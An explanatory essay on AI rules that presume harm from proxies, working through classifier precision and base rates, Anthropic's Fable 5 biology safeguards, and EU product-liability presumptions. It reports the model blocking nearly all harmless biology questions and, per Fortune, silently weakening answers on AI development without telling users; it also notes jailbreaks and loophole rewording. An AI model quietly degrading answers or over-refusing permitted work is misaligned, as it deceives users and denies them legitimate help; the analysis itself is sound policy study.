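# Rules that presume AI behaviour unsafe from a proxy, and loopholes in their exemptions

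## What it means to presume harm from a proxy

Many rules for artificial intelligence (AI) restrict a request, output or action because it has an easily observed feature, before anyone knows whether it will cause harm. The feature might be a biology topic in a question to a chatbot, or the amount of computation used to train a model. It is called a proxy because the rule-maker uses it in place of the harm that the rule is meant to prevent. A presumption is a rule under which people or software treat a case as harmful, or a fact as proved, once the proxy is present. Lawyers have long argued about when the benefits of such rules outweigh their mistakes, and much of that argument applies to AI.

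Suppose that in June 2026 a student asked Claude Fable 5, a model that the AI company Anthropic had just released, how a virus gets into a human cell. The student would very probably have received a flag, though any biology textbook has the answer, because Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

A rule of this kind has five parts. For example, the harm may be that someone uses the model's help to develop a biological weapon. The proxy is then the topic of the request or answer, as recognised by a classifier, a smaller automated system that screens the main model's inputs and outputs. An output class is a category of content that an AI system produces, such as biology advice.

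The third part is the effect of a flag. When Fable 5's safeguards flag a question, a less capable model answers it instead, whereas a stricter rule would have meant a refusal. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, that model was Claude Opus 4.8 at launch. Rule-makers can choose the effect separately from the proxy. Fortune (2026) reported that the biology and cybersecurity safeguards redirected users openly, but that Fable 5 would weaken its own answers to requests about cutting-edge AI development without telling the user. According to Fortune, researchers and developers protested against this concealment.

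Exemptions, the fourth part, are stated classes of cases to which the presumption does not apply. In August 2026 Anthropic retrained the classifier to let through benign uses such as learning biology in class or interpreting laboratory results, so the student's question would now probably reach Fable 5. An exemption becomes a loophole if it lets people continue harmful conduct while obeying the letter of the rule. This depends heavily on the switching cost, which is the effort or expense of changing one's conduct to fit the exemption. If a weapons developer could get the same answer by adding the words "for my homework", the switching cost would be close to zero.

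Finally, a presumption is rebuttable if the affected party can overturn it with evidence, and conclusive if nobody can. Anthropic runs a verification programme that gives life-science professionals access to several other Claude models under more permissive biology safeguards, but the student has no professional status to verify. According to Anthropic's help page, a user who has turned off automatic model switching can edit the message and retry, or send it to a less capable model. But rewording a question gives no evidence about who is asking or why. The presumption is therefore rebuttable for a verified biologist asking about the same topic, at least on the models in the programme, but in practice conclusive for the student.

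### Why rule-makers use proxies

Harm often becomes visible only after it is too late to act on it. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) separates interventions that try to prevent harm from those that respond to it, and argues that the choice depends on the nature of the harm. Prevention is more valuable when harm is irreversible or happens too fast for a remedy to matter, as with an attack on critical infrastructure. But the rule-maker has to predict the harm and may make the rule too broad, which is a serious danger with a technology that has so many uses. Waiting allows society to learn from what goes wrong, but victims are harmed first and then have to seek compensation through slow and uncertain legal processes. Curl and Rozenshtein expect that an effective regime will need some of both.

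Intent is a second difficulty. Scientists who make live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and Anthropic notes that scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating toxic components of snake venom. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that a detailed discussion of virology could help a weapons maker or speed up vaccine research "depending on who is using it and why". A request may not reveal either, and a capable wrongdoer will describe the work as ordinary research. The topic is harder to disguise than the motive, because an answer without the biology would be of little use to the person asking. That is a large part of the topic's appeal as a proxy, but the topic doesn't distinguish the wrongdoer from the vaccine researcher.

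The remaining reason is that finding out the full context takes time and staff, even though someone who knew it could often tell the two apart. Curl and Rozenshtein note that rules aimed at specific uses are more precise than rules aimed at capabilities, but require monitoring and evaluating individual uses, which may be impractical at scale. For example, a developer that cannot interview everyone who asks about viruses can still run a classifier on every message.

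### Rules, standards and the errors built into them

In *Rules and the Rule of Law* (1991), the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer explains why rules of this sort produce mistakes even when people apply them correctly. He describes a rule as a generalisation with a justification behind it. The justification for a minimum driving age is that only responsible people should drive, but the rule uses an age, sixteen, as a substitute for responsibility. It is over-inclusive because it catches harmless cases, such as the careful fifteen-year-old, and under-inclusive because it misses harmful ones, such as the reckless adult. Even a generalisation that seems to fit perfectly may fail in some circumstance nobody could have imagined when writing it.

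On Schauer's account, a generalisation is a rule when people follow it even in cases where it fits badly. He contrasts this with a rule of thumb, which a decision-maker drops whenever it points away from the best result. A restaurant manager who reads "No dogs allowed" as a rule of thumb will admit a well-behaved guide dog and turn away a bear. A manager who treats the sign as a rule has a reason to exclude the guide dog, but the sign gives no reason to exclude the bear. Schauer places these two approaches on a continuum, with a decision-maker between them who judges each case on its merits but counts the value of having a rule as one consideration. A rebuttable presumption also falls between the two, because the proxy settles the case unless someone gives a good enough reason against it.

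A rule is therefore not defective merely because it is over- or under-inclusive, a view that Judith Wagner DeCew attributes to Schauer in her review of his book *Playing by the Rules*. On his view, counter-examples raise the question of whether to keep the rule or revise it. Schauer also observes that an official who excuses the guide dog seems to claim less authority than one who extends the sign to cover bears and pigs, although he warns that this impression depends on a view about which errors of official power are worse. Writing an exemption is like excusing the guide dog, while closing a loophole is like extending the sign. This is one reason people who write AI rules may meet more resistance when they close loopholes than when they add exemptions.

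The alternative to a rule is a standard, a general instruction such as "ensure safe driving", which leaves the police officer to work out what it requires on the road. *Rules versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) treats the choice between them as an economic one. Rules typically take more work to create, because someone has to settle their content before anyone acts. Standards take more work to use, because each person has to guess what the standard will require and each adjudicator has to work it out again afterwards. When the same situation recurs thousands of times, the rule-maker does the analysis once and everyone saves effort on every later case. When a situation is rare or varies greatly, most of the effort spent on writing a rule is wasted, and it takes less work to judge the few cases that arise. Basic biology questions to a chatbot are common and much alike, which favours a rule. A request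 from a vaccine laboratory for months of access to an unrestricted model fits a standard better.

Kaplow's second point is that when people can easily find out what a rule requires, they are more likely to act in line with it than with a standard whose content is settled only later. The same clarity helps people who want to evade the rule, because they can easily see where it stops applying.

Kaplow distinguishes between when a law gets its content and how detailed it is. A rule can contain many carefully drawn exemptions, and a tired official can apply a standard crudely. A fair comparison is therefore between a detailed rule and a standard applied with equal care. Much of the over-inclusion that critics blame on the use of rules comes from how simple those rules are.

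*Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* (Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser, 2014) considers a regulator that may not know what compliance costs firms. Under a standard, the regulator can infer those costs from what firms do and then set more suitable requirements, while firms that guessed wrongly pay to adjust. However, large firms will choose their early conduct to influence the eventual standard. Firms can't influence a rule fixed in advance this way, though they can still search it for gaps.

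### Judging outcomes instead

Some regulators try to avoid proxies for harm altogether. They specify the result a firm must achieve, let the firm choose the means, and hold it responsible if it fails. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) classes European data protection law and British financial regulation as regimes of this type. Its case of the Dutch tax authority shows the appeal of this approach. The tax authority used an automated scoring system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. It argued that no human had decided to discriminate, but the Dutch data protection authority rejected this defence. Because the regime was outcome-based, the regulator had to show only the discriminatory result, not that the tax authority had skipped a required procedure.

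Reed and colleagues criticise the European Union's AI Act for relying on prescribed processes. A regulator can check whether a developer completed the testing and paperwork without learning whether the system is safer. They call the approach over-inclusive, because a requirement that suits credit scoring may be wrong for content moderation, and under-inclusive, because its categories miss risks that nobody foresaw in 2024.

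But outcome-based regulation tends to revert to specifying conduct, as Reed and colleagues describe. Firms want to know what will satisfy the regulator, so the regulator issues guidance. Its enforcement policy then states or implies that a firm that followed the guidance will only have to correct the failure going forward. Regulators also expect firms to install governance systems, but these can only reduce risk, so severe penalties for an isolated failure become hard to justify. On Reed and colleagues' reading, an obligation that looked absolute becomes something like due diligence, which is stricter than reasonable care but well short of a guarantee.

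This reply is persuasive about the drift, but it supports proxies less than their defenders might want. Guidance of this kind usually favours firms, because following it counts as a sign of good conduct and a firm that departs from it can still argue that it achieved the outcome. This presumption of compliance burdens harmless conduct much less than a presumption of harm does. The stronger objection to relying on outcomes alone is that accountability can come too late. Holding a firm to account after it has caused an epidemic is a poor substitute for preventing the epidemic.

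### Where these rules operate

Legislators use proxies mostly to decide which companies or models a law covers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method, which is to set a threshold for some quantity and impose heavier duties on whoever exceeds it. The AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 computational operations in training. Those below the threshold are exempt, often on purpose, so that small firms avoid duties they could not meet. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds "imperfect proxies" because they focus on what people can measure, even when the risk itself is hard to measure, and because they draw a sharp line although most risks rise gradually. A bad threshold in a statute may also last for years, so they want lawmakers to be able to replace the metric as well as the number.

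Developers' usage safeguards, such as the one that caught the student, apply to single requests and outputs. The developer writes the rule, enforces it within seconds and can revise it in weeks, and there is usually no court or outside official to hear a complaint.

An AI agent is a system that chooses its own means of pursuing a goal set by a user. It acts through tool calls, which are requests to other software to do things such as run a command or send a file. Permission rules apply to these actions. For example, a rule might make the agent stop for human approval whenever it requests a shell command, a typed instruction to the operating system. Because the agent chooses the means, the rule's author cannot list in advance everything the agent might try.

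### The vocabulary of error

A false positive is a harmless case that is flagged, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that are flagged. A false negative is a harmful case that is not flagged, and the false negative rate is the share of harmful cases that are not flagged. The base rate is the share of all cases, flagged or not, that are harmful. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful.

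When harm is rare, a low false positive rate does not guarantee high precision, though people often assume it does. Hardly anyone who asks a chatbot about biology is planning an attack, so a safeguard could correctly pass the great majority of harmless questions and still produce flags that are nearly all wrong.

The false positive rate also depends on which cases are counted. Anthropic reported at launch that Fable 5's safeguards triggered on average in less than 5% of sessions. If almost all sessions are harmless, the false positive rate across all uses of the model can't be much higher than 5%. The rate must have been far higher for people asking about biology, because Anthropic was then blocking nearly all biology questions.

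A false positive can come from a rule that covers too much or from a classifier that misidentifies the subject, and better software fixes only the second problem. The student's question in June was about biology, and the classifier recognised it correctly. If flagging it was a mistake, the fault lay in the rule, which covered almost the whole subject. If the classifier had flagged a question about computer viruses as biology, the error would have been in the detection, not the rule.

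Developers may also judge errors by the scope of their rule, where an outsider would judge them by actual harm. Anthropic defines a false positive as a flag on content outside the classifier's intended scope, which includes dual-use work (work that could serve good or bad ends). By that definition, the classifier makes no error when a vaccine researcher's virology question triggers the fallback, even though the question is harmless.

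## Choosing the proxy and measuring how well it predicts harm

A rule-maker who knows which harm to prevent usually has several proxies to choose from. A developer worried about biological weapons could restrict requests by topic, answers by type, an agent's actions by tool call, or access by the user's identity. A legislator might instead regulate every model above a certain size. The choice depends on whether anyone can observe the proxy in time to act, how strongly it predicts harm, how easily a wrongdoer can change it, and who is harmed by its errors.

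### Comparing five proxies

| Proxy | Can anyone observe it in time? | How strongly does it predict harm? | How cheaply can a wrongdoer change it? | Who bears the errors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic of the request | Yes, before the model answers | Weakly, because most people who ask are harmless | Rewording is cheap, but dropping the subject defeats the purpose | Students, patients and researchers |
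| Output class | Only once the model has begun to answer | Better, because the answer shows what help the user would get | With difficulty, because the user wants that content | Users whose answers stop partway |
| Tool call | Yes, if software holds the call before it runs | Unevenly, because one command may serve many purposes | Often cheaply, by using another command | People whose agents stop mid-task |
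| Identity of the user | Yes, once someone has checked it | Weakly for nationality, better for a verified job | Cheaply for a new account, expensively for a verified post | People outside recognised institutions or countries |
| Size of the model | Yes, before release | Weakly, because it shows nothing about the use | Only the developer can change it | Developers of harmless large models, and the public if a small model is dangerous |

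Model size is the easiest of these to observe early, because the developer knows it before anyone uses the model, but it is also the least directly connected to harm. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so a rule based on size would treat them alike, although Anthropic offers one to everybody and the other only to vetted users. Size can also be a poor guide to capability. Anthropic reported at launch that Mythos 5 had trained a genomics model that outperformed a model 100 times its size, recently published in *Science*. Anthropic had not yet published the results, but if they hold up, ranking the two genomics models by size would put the less capable one first.

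Testing capability directly costs more than using a proxy but is more informative. Anthropic appears to use such tests to decide which models need strict biology safeguards. Its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that Opus 5 is less capable than Fable 5 at long research tasks, so it does not pass biology questions to a weaker model. The later Opus 5.5 is more capable, so Anthropic gave it classifiers similar to Fable 5's.

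Topic and output class are closer to the harm. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, classifiers check every request to Fable 5, along with the files, search results and stored memory that the model reads, so a flag may come from text the user never typed. Output class is known later than topic but is more informative. A question about how manufacturers grow a vaccine virus could lead to a paragraph of history or a laboratory protocol, and only the answer shows which. However, software may have to cut off an answer after the user has received part of it.

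Identity varies most in how easily a wrongdoer can change it. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes attempts to copy a model's capabilities by collecting its answers through thousands of fake accounts, a practice known as distillation. In September 2026 Anthropic blocked a technique that distillers had used to extract the model's reasoning, but at first only for new accounts on its API. Account age is easy to check, but anyone who already has an older account passes. A verified job at a research institute is much harder to fake.

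Identity rules also wrongly restrict different people than topic rules do. *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, an essay by an anonymous biologist, recounts that Fable 5 went offline after the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals. Nationality is hard to change, but it is a very poor predictor of whether someone intends harm. Verification also excludes people. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards for vetted scientists, only a set of US organisations could use it. A topic rule's errors affect everyone interested in the subject. The biologist mainly fears that Anthropic's public claims about biological risk will invite excessive regulation. The essay imagines every new model having to carry the safeguards that Fable 5 had at launch, which would block questions about personal health and undergraduate coursework.

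Developers can therefore benefit from combining proxies. Anthropic uses topic to decide which requests need protection and identity to decide who may have looser safeguards, and for its Opus models it also considers what it calls "account trust signals". A second proxy helps only if it adds information, as a verified employer does by showing something about the user that the topic doesn't. A second topic classifier trained on similar examples will probably repeat many of the first one's mistakes.

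### How precision depends on the base rate

Suppose a classifier flags 95% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones. A harmful request is then 95 times as likely as a harmless one to receive a flag, which sounds like an excellent test. But the share of flags that are correct also depends on how common harmful requests are:

precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the base rate, d is the share of harmful requests that the classifier flags (one minus the false negative rate), and f is the false positive rate. The numerator is the share of all requests that are both harmful and flagged, and the denominator is the share of all requests that are flagged.

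If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a million requests contain 100 harmful ones and 999,900 harmless ones. The classifier flags 95 of the harmful requests and 9,999 of the harmless ones. Precision is 95 divided by 10,094, or about 0.9%, so more than 99 flags in every 100 are wrong. Still, a flag raises the probability that a request is harmful from 0.01% to about 0.9%.

Changing only the base rate gives these results for a million requests:

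| Base rate | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9.5 | about 10,000 | 0.09% |

The number of false flags hardly changes, because nearly all requests are harmless in every row. For the same reason, catching more of the harmful requests raises precision only slightly. At a base rate of one in 10,000, a classifier that caught every harmful request would have a precision of 1%. Halving the false positive rate instead would nearly double precision, to 1.9%. For half of all flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall from one in 100 to about one in 10,500.

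Precision does not count the five harmful requests that the classifier missed. When a single missed request could lead to catastrophe, those five may matter more than the 9,999 false flags. A rule-maker therefore also needs the false negative rate, and may reasonably accept low precision if a wrong flag inconveniences the user only slightly.

Applying the classifier where harm is more common can improve precision. Suppose biology accounts for one request in 20 and includes all the harmful ones. The base rate among biology requests is then one in 500, and a classifier with the same error rates would flag 95 harmful requests and 499 harmless ones, a precision of 16%. In practice, the false positive rate would be hard to keep at 1%, because a harmless biology question looks much more like a harmful one than a request for a poem does.

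An overall false positive rate can hide a very uneven burden. If the classifier flagged a fifth of harmless biology requests and no harmless requests on any other subject, its overall rate would still be about 1%. Anyone judging a topic rule should therefore ask for the false positive rate within that topic.

The base rate is usually the least certain number in the calculation. Wrongdoers hide their intentions, so nobody can count harmful requests directly, and the figure of one in 10,000 is an assumption. The rate may also change with the model. Anthropic expects attackers to try harder to bypass the safeguards on its most capable models because success would be worth more. A rate estimated on an older model could therefore be too low for its successor.

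### The Fable 5 safeguards at launch

Anthropic had long blocked a narrow set of requests related to biological weapons. When it released Fable 5 in June 2026, it said it was no longer certain this was enough. Its models had become better at practical science, and it was worried about well-resourced groups seeking help with dangerous research.

Its example was a test involving adeno-associated viruses, which gene therapies use to carry genes into cells. Several models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell. Mythos-class models, the tier that includes Fable 5, beat specialised protein models even though Anthropic had not trained them for the task. This is some evidence of a dangerous ability, but designing a harmful virus would require much more than predicting shell assembly, which Anthropic describes as the simplest viral trait to predict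 in this setting.

Anthropic responded by sending most biology and chemistry requests to the weaker Opus 4.8, though it knew that many of them were harmless. In August it explained that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed general access to the stronger model by weeks or months. Using a very broad proxy allowed it to release that model for everything else.

The company describes the classifier's breadth as a deliberate safety margin. It divides biology content into clearly harmful, dual-use, very likely benign and clearly benign, and the margin is the very likely benign content that the classifier blocks. The margin is useful because wrongdoers disguise their requests, and a classifier that blocked only harmful and dual-use content would miss requests disguised just well enough to seem very likely benign.

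Measurements of the problem varied by tester. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis saw Fable 5 fall back on roughly 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly science questions. Vals AI, another testing firm, reported that the model refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Both results are consistent with Anthropic's figure of less than 5% of sessions, since a typical session contains little biology.

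### A small test of the launch safeguards

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a test by one individual, measured the effect subject by subject. The tester used the first 15 questions in each of eight subjects from MMLU, a public collection of multiple-choice academic exam questions, for a total of 120. Three subjects (high-school mathematics, philosophy and econometrics) had no plausible connection with the safeguards. Another three (high-school biology, college chemistry and college medicine) were ordinary coursework close to the restricted area. The tester expected flags in the last two, virology and computer security.

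A script put each of the 120 questions to Fable 5 in a separate session, told it each time to reply only with a letter, and recorded whether an answer or an error came back. It then did the same with Opus 4.8. Fable 5's safeguards blocked 43 questions, or 36%, while Opus 4.8 answered all 120. The safeguards blocked all 15 questions in high-school biology, 11 in virology, nine in college chemistry and eight in college medicine. One blocked question was about natural selection in giraffes. No questions were blocked in the other four subjects, which included computer security.

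The comparison with Opus 4.8 is the best part of the design because it makes the script or the wording of the questions an unlikely cause of the errors. Of the 45 coursework questions close to biology and chemistry, 32 failed, compared with none of the 45 unrelated ones, a difference too large to be an accident. The pattern fits Anthropic's statement that it had blocked nearly all biology.

The 36% figure is much less informative because it depends on the mix of subjects. With more biology questions and fewer philosophy questions, the rate would have been higher. Whatever the mix, it wouldn't show how often ordinary users were blocked. Eleven of the 43 blocks were on virology questions, where Anthropic intended its classifier to fire. The tester counted them as false positives because the questions were harmless, but they were probably correct flags under Anthropic's definition.

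The tester also emphasizes that high-school biology did worse than virology. With 15 questions in each subject, the difference is only four questions and could be chance. Even if the true failure rate for high-school biology were 85%, all 15 questions would fail about one time in 11. The tester took the questions from the start of each list rather than at random, and tested the safeguards at only one point in time. Because every question was harmless, the test could not measure how many dangerous requests the classifier missed.

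The tester found no blocks in computer security, which seems to conflict with Vals AI's result of nearly 100%. The tester suggests that the cybersecurity classifier may react more to code and operational tasks than to general knowledge. If Vals AI's questions involved code or operational tasks, both results could be right.

A block was also more disruptive in this setting than in the chat application. The tester used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and received an error message instead of an answer from Opus 4.8. The tester warned that one such error could halt a larger job shared by several agents. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* also mentions users whose sessions stopped partway through a task after a harmless request.

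### Redrawing the boundary

When Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 after the suspension, it first added a stricter classifier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, this classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

In August, Anthropic narrowed its biology safeguards. It rewrote the classifier's constitution, the written rules that separate restricted from permitted content, to describe harmless uses in much more detail. It also consulted experts inside and outside the company and retrained the classifier on new examples produced from the revised rules. The new rules allowed questions about symptoms or laboratory results, and the retraining taught the classifier to recognise them.

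Anthropic reported that biology fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products in testing. The effect on total fallbacks would be smaller. For example, if biology had caused half of them and the rest had stayed the same, the total would have fallen by about 42.5%.

Fable 5 still hands much professional biology work to a fallback model. The restricted areas include virology, toxicology, drug design and molecular design, and Anthropic advises against using Fable 5 for professional biology research or drug development. Some harmless questions still fall within the safety margin. Flagged biology requests now go to Opus 5, which is more capable than the original fallback, Opus 4.8, so users lose less than they did at launch.

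Anthropic kept the same basic boundary when it released Fable 5.1 in September, and continued to send life-science research and development to its Opus models. It also described the earlier improvement as 85% fewer flags on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine, whereas in August it had applied that figure to all biology fallbacks. Both statements can be true only if elementary questions made up nearly all of the fallbacks, or if fallbacks on professional questions fell by a similar amount. The second possibility would need explaining, since Anthropic meant to keep blocking professional questions.

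The latest version, Fable 5.2, followed on 9 November 2026. Flagged biology questions still go to Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that the company has recently expanded the verification programme through which biomedical research organisations can apply for Mythos. Since August, then, Anthropic has eased restrictions on professional biologists mostly by checking who they are, while the topics that trigger a fallback have stayed much the same.

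Some errors now also cost users money. To disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, Anthropic charges for biology requests that its classifier stops before the model produces any output. It justifies the charge by saying that biology is among the categories with the lowest false positive rates as of September 2026. But it does not count a flag on dual-use research as a false positive, so a toxicologist with a harmless question may pay for a flag that Anthropic records as correct.

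### What a lower fallback rate leaves open

Fewer fallbacks benefit harmless users, but we can learn almost nothing from them about how many dangerous requests get through. In the earlier calculation, the classifier flagged 10,094 requests, of which 95 were harmful. An 85% reduction would leave 1,514 flags, however many of the harmful requests the new classifier still caught. If it caught all 95, its precision would rise to 6.3% with no loss of safety. If it dropped 85% of the old flags at random, it would catch only about 14 harmful requests and let 81 more through.

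Flags can also become rarer because the developer permits more. Anthropic expects about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in Claude Code with Fable 5.1, partly because it now allows the model to look for software vulnerabilities. Accepting the added risk may be sensible, but counting flags cannot show whether it is. The count from live use also depends on users' habits. After a fallback, the conversation stays with the weaker model until the user switches back, so later biology questions may never reach Fable 5's classifier. The count also leaves out people who have given up asking about biology.

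Anthropic says it verified that the retrained classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content. It gave no false negative rate with that statement, and "generally" could cover a wide range. There also seems to be little outside checking of the wider risk. *Made with Fable 5.1* describes external testing of the cybersecurity safeguards. However, *Review of the CB risk determination*, a critique of Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological risk from Mythos 5.1, points out that the company disclosed no independent evaluation of that risk. The critique concerns what the model can do, not how well the classifier works, but readers have little evidence for checking Anthropic's claims about either.

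The August change plausibly reduced safety only slightly. The launch boundary was so broad that Anthropic could remove many flags without touching the areas it considers dangerous, and it says it kept blocking those. Better evidence would come from running the old and new classifiers on the same harmful requests and publishing the share each missed. Some of these requests should be disguised as coursework or medical questions, because the new rules allow those uses.

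## Deciding what a flag does and how it can be rebutted

What should happen after a flag depends on more than how often flags are right, because a harsher effect usually requires a better proxy. If one flag in 100 is correct, suspending everyone flagged would be absurd, but keeping a record of their requests might be sensible.

### The range of effects

A flag's mildest effect is logging. The request goes through as usual and the developer keeps a record, which stops nothing by itself but may reveal a pattern later. According to OpenAI's safety report, the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the most serious cyber risks are easier to assess across a whole operation than in any single action.

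Human reviewers can weigh the context, but their time is limited. OpenAI lists the limited precision of its monitoring as a remaining risk, because false positives lengthen the queue and can delay the discovery of real attackers. A wrong flag can therefore do harm even if the user never notices it.

A fallback, such as Fable 5's, gives the user a weaker answer, while a refusal gives none. Suspension also stops everything else the user does with the account, and sometimes affects other people. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes what happens when suspicious activity through its API, the interface other companies use to build on its models, passes certain thresholds. If a company attaches a separate identifier to each of its users, OpenAI may suspend only the user concerned, after warnings and human review. Otherwise it may suspend the whole company's access to the model for seven days,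 unless an appeal succeeds sooner. One customer's requests could therefore interrupt the service for all the company's other customers.

A shifted burden of proof takes effect only after someone has been hurt. A court then treats a disputed fact as proved unless the defendant disproves it, but nobody blocks the product.

### When to restrict

Let p be the probability that a flagged case is harmful, C the cost of restricting a harmless case, and H the harm that the restriction prevents when the case is harmful. Restricting costs (1 − p) × C on average, because the cost arises only if the case is harmless. Leaving the case alone costs p × H. Restricting is therefore better when

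p × H > (1 − p) × C

which rearranges to

p > C / (C + H)

If H is a thousand times C, the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. If H equals C, it is 50%.

When the developer knows only that a case was flagged, p is the classifier's precision. In the earlier example, precision was 0.9% when one request in 10,000 was harmful. That is nine times the 0.1% threshold, so restricting flagged requests would be worthwhile even though nearly all the flags were wrong. If only one request in 100,000 were harmful, precision would be 0.09%, just below the threshold, and the developer should not restrict flagged requests. So the decision can depend on a base rate that nobody can measure well.

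The developer should also apply the test to each kind of flagged request separately. A broad biology rule may pass on average because some virology requests are dangerous, even though it would fail badly for the questions about giraffes that it also catches. Exempting those questions would spare harmless users trouble and barely reduce safety.

### Why a milder effect can justify a weaker proxy

Suppose that refusing a harmless request does 10 units of harm and refusing a harmful one prevents 1,000. Refusal is then justified when the probability that a request is harmful exceeds 10/1,010, or about 1%. If a fallback does only 1 unit of harm to the harmless user and prevents as much harm as refusal, its threshold is about 0.1%, so the developer can act on a proxy that is roughly ten times weaker.

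However, the fallback model may give an attacker some help. If the fallback prevents only 500 units of harm, its threshold rises to 1/501, or 0.2%. That is still well below the threshold for refusal, because the fallback prevents half as much harm as refusal but places only a tenth of the burden on a harmless user. Logging might place a burden of 0.01 units on a harmless user, but if it prevented only 1 unit of harm, its threshold would be about 1%, no lower than for refusal. A milder effect justifies a weaker proxy only if it reduces the burden on harmless users by a larger proportion than it reduces the harm prevented.

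These thresholds show when each effect is better than doing nothing, but the developer also has to choose between effects. In this example, a harmless user loses 9 more units from a refusal than from a fallback, while refusing a harmful user prevents another 500 units of harm. Refusal is therefore better than the fallback only when p exceeds 9/509, or about 1.8%. The developer should do nothing below 0.2%, use the fallback between 0.2% and 1.8%, and refuse above that.

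### Where the calculation fails

The value of H is usually a guess. To make the guess easier to examine, we can calculate how large H must be for restricting to be worthwhile. The earlier classifier produced 9,999 false flags and 95 correct ones, so restricting was worthwhile if H was more than about 105 times C. People can debate whether H is that large without agreeing on exactly how much harm an epidemic would do.

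A large enough guess at H will justify almost any restriction. If H is a million times C, the threshold is about one in a million. This is far below the assumed base rate of one in 10,000, so the developer should restrict every request, including requests for poems, and would not need a classifier. If that conclusion seems absurd, there is reason to doubt the estimate of H, or the assumption that C stays the same when the restriction covers everybody.

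H also includes only the harm that the restriction prevents, which may be much less than the harm an attacker could do. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) predicted that many models with cyber capabilities would soon be widely available, including open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. An attacker who can get equivalent help elsewhere loses little from a refusal. Attackers can also get past the safeguard. OpenAI reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute needed about ten hours of manual work to find a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that defeats the safeguards. The jailbreak succeeded on 77.8% of a set of prohibited cyber requests when allowed 200 attempts at each.

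The calculation also doesn't account for errors that fall repeatedly on the same people. It gives the same total whether 1,000 users each lose one answer or one security researcher loses 1,000. Losing one answer is a nuisance, but the researcher has in effect lost the tool. If the researcher was looking for flaws to fix, C also includes the attacks that the fixes would have prevented.

Repeated flags can also be weaker evidence than they look. A second flag would multiply the odds of harm by 95 again only if it were independent of the first, and a researcher's flags all have the same harmless cause, the researcher's job. OpenAI tracks risk over time through strikes against accounts, with expert review as cases escalate. The review matters a great deal because a strike count alone could mostly identify people who work in security.

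### Presumptions that a manufacturer can rebut

In a claim for compensation, wrongly blaming the manufacturer costs it about as much as wrongly rejecting the claim costs the victim. When C equals H, the threshold is 50%, which resembles the "more likely than not" test that English civil courts apply. But someone injured by an AI product may struggle to meet even that threshold, because the manufacturer holds the logs, the source code and the test results.

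The European Union's Product Liability Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2853*) uses rebuttable presumptions. It covers software, including AI systems, but not free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Under Article 10, claimants must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage. They do not have to prove that the manufacturer was at fault.

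A court must presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence after a claimant has presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible.
- The claimant shows that the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement intended to protect against the risk of the damage suffered.
- The claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use or under ordinary circumstances.

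A failure to disclose evidence is a fairly weak sign of a defect, since the company may have kept poor records. But presuming a defect gives the company a strong reason to produce evidence that nobody else has. The presumption based on breaking a safety requirement is narrow because the requirement must relate to the damage. If a device breaks a rule on protection against hacking and its battery then burns someone, that breach does not help the claimant.

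Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) points out that a recall does not create a presumption by itself, although a court may consider it. This is sensible, because a company would have a reason to delay a recall if it expected the recall to count as proof of a defect.

Suppose an AI-guided lawnmower leaves the lawn it has mowed all summer and hits a neighbour's car. The neighbour shows that the mower obviously malfunctioned, so the court presumes it was defective. The manufacturer can then try to rebut the presumption with logs showing that a vandal smashed the mower's sensor that morning. If the court accepts this explanation, the presumption no longer applies. If the presumption were conclusive, the court would have to treat the mower as defective despite the logs.

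One rule in the same directive works more like a conclusive presumption. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then sells it counts as its manufacturer, even if it proves that someone else built the product. But the company can avoid liability by proving that the defect was in a part the modification didn't affect. This is an exemption rather than a rebuttal, because the company still counts as the manufacturer.

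Under Article 10, the court also presumes that a defect caused the damage if the claimant has established the defect and the damage is typical of it. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely but faces excessive difficulties in proving them, particularly because of technical complexity. The defendant can rebut all these presumptions.

Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*, a law firm commentary, argues that the presumptions might significantly erode the claimant's burden of proof. This risk seems smaller where the claimant must still show that a defect is likely. Much will depend on how readily courts find the claimant's difficulties excessive. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) reports that Finland and Sweden have dropped the word "excessive", which makes the presumption easier to obtain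 there, even though the directive is meant to provide the same level of protection everywhere.

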